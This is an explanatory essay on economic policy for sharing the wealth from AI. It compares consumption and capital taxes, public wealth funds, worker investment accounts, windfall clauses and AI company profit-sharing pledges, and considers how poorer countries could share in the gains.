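A permanent 25% tax on purchases has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages combined with a one-time 20% tax on the wealth people already own. Someone with $100 can buy goods worth $80 before tax, whether the money came from a job or an inheritance. The purchase tax does not penalise saving, because the rate is the same whenever people spend. A tax on investment income does, and the penalty is larger when returns are high. A 40% tax on investment income reduces the value of savings after 30 years by 44% if they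 earn 5% a year, but by 85% if they earn 18%.

Consumption taxes are often said to hurt the poor, who spend most of their income. Korinek and Lockwood would avoid this by paying everyone an equal sum from the revenue. Suppose one person buys $20,000 of goods before tax and another buys $200,000. A 25% tax raises $55,000. If the government divides this equally between them, the first person gains a net $22,500 and the second loses the same amount.

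They apply the same reasoning to taxes on AI and distinguish ordinary returns from rents, which are profits above the minimum needed to attract investment.

| What the government taxes | When Korinek and Lockwood would use the tax |
|---|---|
| AI services and robot services that people buy for themselves | As labour income shrinks |
| Chips, datacentres and robots | Mainly if AI systems come to use much of the economy's output themselves |
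| Rents, such as those from land, radio spectrum, unique datasets or a monopoly | At any stage, where officials can identify them |

A household would therefore pay tax on its AI subscription, while a hospital using the same model to plan treatments would not. A tax on all computing power would discourage the hospital from using the model too. Anthropic lists levies on computing power among several possible policies for a time of unprecedented unemployment, but says it is not ready to recommend any of them. OpenAI's proposals also include raising more revenue from capital.

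Much later, in Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, AI systems might use a growing share of output for their own purposes, such as building more datacentres. Taxes on human consumption would miss that share, so governments would have to tax AI capital directly. A higher tax would give people more now but leave less capital to grow. In a simple version of the model, the best yearly tax rate on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, often put at about 4%. At that rate, $100 trillion of AI capital would provide $4 trillion a year.

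Trammell and Patel accept that a flat consumption tax with equal payments to everyone need not discourage saving. But it would not stop ownership from concentrating, because an owner who reinvests nearly everything pays very little tax for decades. A consumption tax could give everyone an income. If governments also want to keep a few people from owning nearly everything, they have to tax capital itself and accept slower growth.

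Trammell and Patel think taxing large inheritances is a good place to start. Around half of what people leave to their heirs is money they had meant to spend themselves, so taxing it should do less to discourage saving. Taxing land and minerals would do even less harm, since nobody can move them abroad, but natural resources account for only about 5% of world income.

### Accounts, wage insurance and public funds

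Taxes redistribute income after someone has earned it. Several proposals would instead give people part of the capital in advance.

Anthropic's framework builds on Trump Accounts, the investment accounts that the American government has begun to open for children. It would extend them first to young adults entering work and to people in occupations that AI is likely to disrupt, and eventually to everyone of working age. People could withdraw money to retrain or move house. The accounts can now hold only index funds, according to the summary published with Amodei's June essay, but Anthropic would let them hold shares in AI companies.

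A $5,000 government deposit in an account that grew by 7% a year would be worth about $7,000 after five years and $19,000 after 20. If capital earned 18% a year instead, it would be worth about $11,000 after five years and $137,000 after 20. The accounts would therefore grow most in the futures where people need them most, but even then they would be too small to replace a salary after five years.

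Wage insurance would help sooner. Someone who lost a $60,000 job and took one paying $40,000 might receive half the difference, or $10,000 a year, for two years. Anthropic cites American evidence that such schemes get people back to work and pay for themselves through lower unemployment benefits and higher income tax. Studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. The insurance also does nothing for people who cannot find a job.

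A public wealth fund invests on behalf of a whole population. Norway built the largest one from oil revenue. That fund holds $2.1 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each Norwegian, according to The Fulcrum. The fund now contributes more to the public budget than oil profits do. OpenAI, which calls its policy ideas "early and exploratory", wants a similar fund for AI. *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026) reports that this fund would give every citizen a stake in AI companies and the businesses that adopt their products. The proposal leaves governments and AI companies to work out where the first money would come from.

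Senator Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced in June 2026, would impose a one-time 50% tax on large AI companies, payable in shares. Munis (2026), in *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’*, reports that the tax would apply to AI companies with annual sales above $200 million. Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay every American $1,000 a year from a 5% dividend.

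The fund would receive enough money if the companies could pay the dividend. Its half of the shares would bring in $350 billion a year, but the other shareholders would receive the same, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annual revenue of about $100 billion, and neither made a profit. The bill would also cover the AI businesses of larger technology firms, but the companies would probably need much higher profits to make regular payments on this scale. Sanders was asked what would happen if the companies stayed unprofitable, and he replied that the public could not lose money on shares it had received for nothing.

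Altman told Sanders that he supports public ownership but not a 50% stake. OpenAI has suggested giving the federal government 5%, according to Black Engineer's *America's New AI and Quantum Tech Strategy*. That stake was worth about $43 billion at the company's valuation then, or roughly $125 per American. The public may want a larger stake. In a survey reported in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026), 69% supported making big AI companies transfer half their stock to a public wealth fund.

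Critics object that the government would become both shareholder and regulator. This matters particularly for pacing AI development, because a state that relied on AI dividends would lose money whenever it delayed a dangerous model. The government could reduce the conflict by remaining a passive owner, as it is at the chipmaker Intel, where it has no board seats. Sanders wants voting shares and equal representation on boards so that the public can block harmful decisions. This would give the public more control, but also give politicians more opportunity to favour companies in which the government owns shares.

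Someone also has to decide who gets the money. Fortune (2026) points out that income from the American government's existing shareholdings goes back to the government with no set purpose. No current rule would direct income from AI shares to people who had lost work. President Trump's officials disagree about this. Munis reports that the commerce secretary supports a wealth fund, while the treasury secretary would rather put shares into Trump Accounts.

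### Voluntary promises from AI companies

Before it becomes extremely profitable, a company could also commit to sharing its future profits. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, under which an AI developer promises to give away a rising share of its profits if they ever become very large compared with the world economy. Signing costs little at first, because most companies never expect to owe anything.

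If world output were $100 trillion, a clause might take nothing from a company's first $100 billion of yearly profit, 1% of profit between $100 billion and $1 trillion, and 20% of profit in the bracket above $1 trillion. A company earning $500 billion would owe $4 billion, and one earning $2 trillion would owe $209 billion. The rates matter less than whether anyone could make the company pay. A company that owed hundreds of billions of dollars could afford a very long legal fight or move its profits to a subsidiary that had never signed the clause.

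Korinek and Lockwood still include windfall clauses among the measures to prepare now, but the promises companies made in 2026 are looser. In October, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced a fund that would receive 5% of the company's shares if stockholders approved. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline. As with a windfall clause, the fund's share can grow with the company's success, but the board can decide not to add anything. At Anthropic's valuation of nearly $1 trillion earlier in the year, the first 5% was worth about $50 billion.

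The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic owns, so it can give money directly to displaced workers, which would be difficult for an ordinary charity. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* quotes philanthropy specialists on the drawbacks. Unlike an American foundation, this kind of company does not have to distribute at least 5% of its endowment each year, and it has to disclose less. One of the specialists, accounting professor Brian Mittendorf, described the announcement as "more of an intention to do things in the future".

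Elon Musk recommended giving shares directly to the public and promised one SpaceX share to every American child. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) valued the promise at $10.7 billion, or $146 per child. Giving the same amount to every child avoids disputes about who deserves help, but $146 is far too little to replace a parent's lost wages.

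### Which companies and workers would profit

All the plans to share AI companies' profits assume that there will be large profits to share. *Transformative AI and Firms*, by Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, considers what would happen if anyone could hire an AI genius cheaply. Useful ideas would become plentiful, but a company might struggle to profit from them, because its competitors could generate the same ideas or work out its secrets. The profits would go to whoever owned something that remained scarce, which might be chips, land or a factory that competitors could not quickly copy.

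Strong competition among AI developers would pass much of the benefit to customers through lower prices, which would help people who own no shares. It would also make a 5% stake in an AI laboratory worth much less than supporters of such stakes hope. A public fund that invested across the whole economy, as OpenAI suggests, would be safer than one that held only shares in AI companies. If a few developers kept a large lead instead, their monopoly profits would be among the rents that Korinek and Lockwood would tax heavily.

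The design of AI systems affects how workers share the gains as well. Chatterji and colleagues describe a model in which AI either completes projects by itself or only helps people to solve problems. AI that works by itself adds more to total output, but the most knowledgeable workers gain most. AI that only assists benefits less knowledgeable workers more and adds less to output. Most companies would choose whichever was more profitable for them. (Chatterji was OpenAI's chief economist when the paper came out, although the company did not support the work.)

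Governments might use taxes to influence which technologies companies develop. A tax on robots, for instance, would give companies a reason to develop tools that make workers more productive instead. Korinek and Lockwood cite research by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz in which this is worthwhile when redistributing income afterwards is costly. But it stops working once AI has made most labour nearly worthless. From then on, governments would do better to steer research towards making food, housing and other necessities cheaper. Trammell and Patel also think trying to keep human labour essential permanently is hopeless. Governments would therefore still need other measures, although steering research can give them more time to introduce them.

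### Losing the power to bargain

People who no longer earn wages would depend on others agreeing to support them. *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares their position with that of citizens in some oil-rich states. A government that gets its money from oil needs productive, educated taxpayers less, so it may invest less in them and ignore their demands. Drago and Laine fear that AI could give governments and companies everywhere a similar source of income.

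One theory of how democracy spread supports this concern. Industrialisation concentrated workers in factories whose owners needed them, so workers could organise, strike and demand the vote. If AI ran the factories, a strike would cost the owners nothing. A ruler with an obedient robot army would not need to fear a revolt either.

Norway shows that oil wealth need not destroy democracy. This example is only partly comforting, because Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and its economy still needs Norwegian workers. Pensioners are another counterexample. They no longer work, but they have great influence in most democracies because they vote. However, working-age voters pay for these pensions and expect to receive their own later, so they also have reason to keep the system going.

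Trammell and Patel reply that redistribution could become easier as long as democracy survives. Governments today let people keep much of what they earn so that they will work hard and start businesses. That reason would disappear if AI did the work, and many people already regard inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. They also argue that people can have power without contributing to production, because the ability to destroy may be widely shared even when the ability to produce is not. In their view, societies could deliberately design ways for ordinary people to keep real influence, much as people started going to the gym when their jobs stopped keeping them fit.

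The point about redistribution is persuasive if elections remain free and effective, but people worried about lost bargaining power doubt that they will. Relying on a capacity for destruction is much less attractive. The most obvious example is an engineered disease, and governments have overwhelming reasons to keep that power from spreading. Courts, armed forces that can refuse illegal orders and limits on surveillance are safer protections, and legislators can strengthen them while people still have influence through their labour.

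### What has to exist before the gains arrive

This argument makes rules that would take a large share from a few people more urgent than some other measures, because such rules are easier to pass before anyone knows who those people will be. Sanders already complains that AI companies can spend enormous sums to defeat candidates who want to regulate them, and much richer owners would have more money to spend and more to lose.

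Workers should therefore acquire shares early. Anthropic's *Economic Research* programme prioritises studying how they could obtain a stake in AI-driven growth before disruption arrives. Shares bought early would insure workers against lost wages, though they may not be a bargain, because today's prices already include investors' hopes. If AI replaces labour, the shares become more valuable as wages fall. If AI disappoints, the shares earn little, but people still have their jobs. A government that waited and then seized shares would raise more money at first, but investors would expect it to do so again and might stop investing.

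Early action can also fail, because a later legislature could spend a wealth fund on something else. People would probably resist losing shares held in their own names, but they can sell those shares, and in an economy without wages they might never be able to buy them back. Trammell and Patel suggest that governments may need to limit how fast people spend their capital. Such limits conflict with Anthropic's plan to allow withdrawals for retraining. Those withdrawals would help in a temporary downturn but could leave people without an income in a permanent one. A compromise would be to let account holders withdraw the earnings but not the original capital.

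Tax collection also needs preparation. A country with a working value-added tax, which businesses collect at each stage of production, can quickly extend it to AI services, while a country without one may need years. International rules on taxing capital are also urgent, because governments can put pressure on tax havens while those economies are small. Trammell and Patel point out that if robot factories made a haven's economy larger than all others combined, it could threaten the countries trying to punish it.

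Decisions about tax rates, a basic income for everyone and any tax on AI capital can mostly wait. The right levels depend on how far wages fall, and setting them now would risk taxing investment for a problem that may never come. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, notes that governments introduced modern income taxes in the early twentieth century, and value-added taxes later, in response to large changes in the economy. These responses were sometimes late. But those governments also needed their people as workers, so the history is less reassuring if AI removes that need.

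### Poorer countries and late access

Nearly all these proposals deal with how income is distributed within a rich country, usually the United States. Anthropic says its framework's principles are meant to be global, but its detailed measures are American. Sanders justifies his fund by saying that AI companies built their models on the work of millions of people. Many of those people live outside the United States, but the fund would pay Americans.

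Low-income countries could lose their main way of catching up. For about 75 years they have on average grown faster than rich countries, because imported machines and methods made their plentiful labour much more productive. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or end if machines no longer need workers. If one country has $200,000 of capital per person, another has $10,000, and both earn and reinvest at the same rates, the first stays 20 times as rich indefinitely. Oil or minerals may help some countries, but foreigners own much of the developing world's natural wealth, including about half of South Africa's.

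Many governments would also struggle to deliver help. According to a figure cited by Anthropic, only 52% of the world's people have any form of social protection. Reliable systems for identifying people and sending them money would be useful with or without AI, and they take years to build. A poor country without datacentres can still tax the AI services its people buy from foreign companies, so Korinek and Lockwood's approach is more practical there than a datacentre tax. But a tax on those services will raise little if people lose their jobs and can buy very little.

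Rich countries or AI companies could share models, computing power or revenue. Giving away a model costs little, but a country still needs chips and electricity to run many copies of it. Guaranteed time in a foreign datacentre would provide both, although the host could withdraw it in a dispute. Money is more flexible, but donors have to agree to keep paying unless poorer countries receive shares that they own outright. MacAskill and Moorhouse would like the United States and China to make a promise to each other that offers nothing to countries that could never win the race. Both powers would gain insurance from the deal, but a poor country would have little to offer in return.

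Sharing money would not ensure that people in different countries get new medicines at the same time. If medicine advanced ten times as fast, as Amodei predicts, a country that received new medicines ten years late would be behind by as much progress as medicine now makes in a century. People can be unable to get a drug that costs a few dollars to make if the patent holder charges thousands, or if their country has no agency able to approve it and no clinics to deliver it.

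Plans for sharing AI wealth give much less attention to poorer countries' access to new medicines than to taxes and dividends. Governments that pay for AI-driven research could require developers to license any resulting medicine to manufacturers in those countries. Developers would object less if this condition were set before anyone knew which medicines would be worth billions. Regulators in poorer countries could also agree in advance to rely on trusted foreign approvals, so that a sudden increase in new drugs would not make patients wait longer for them.
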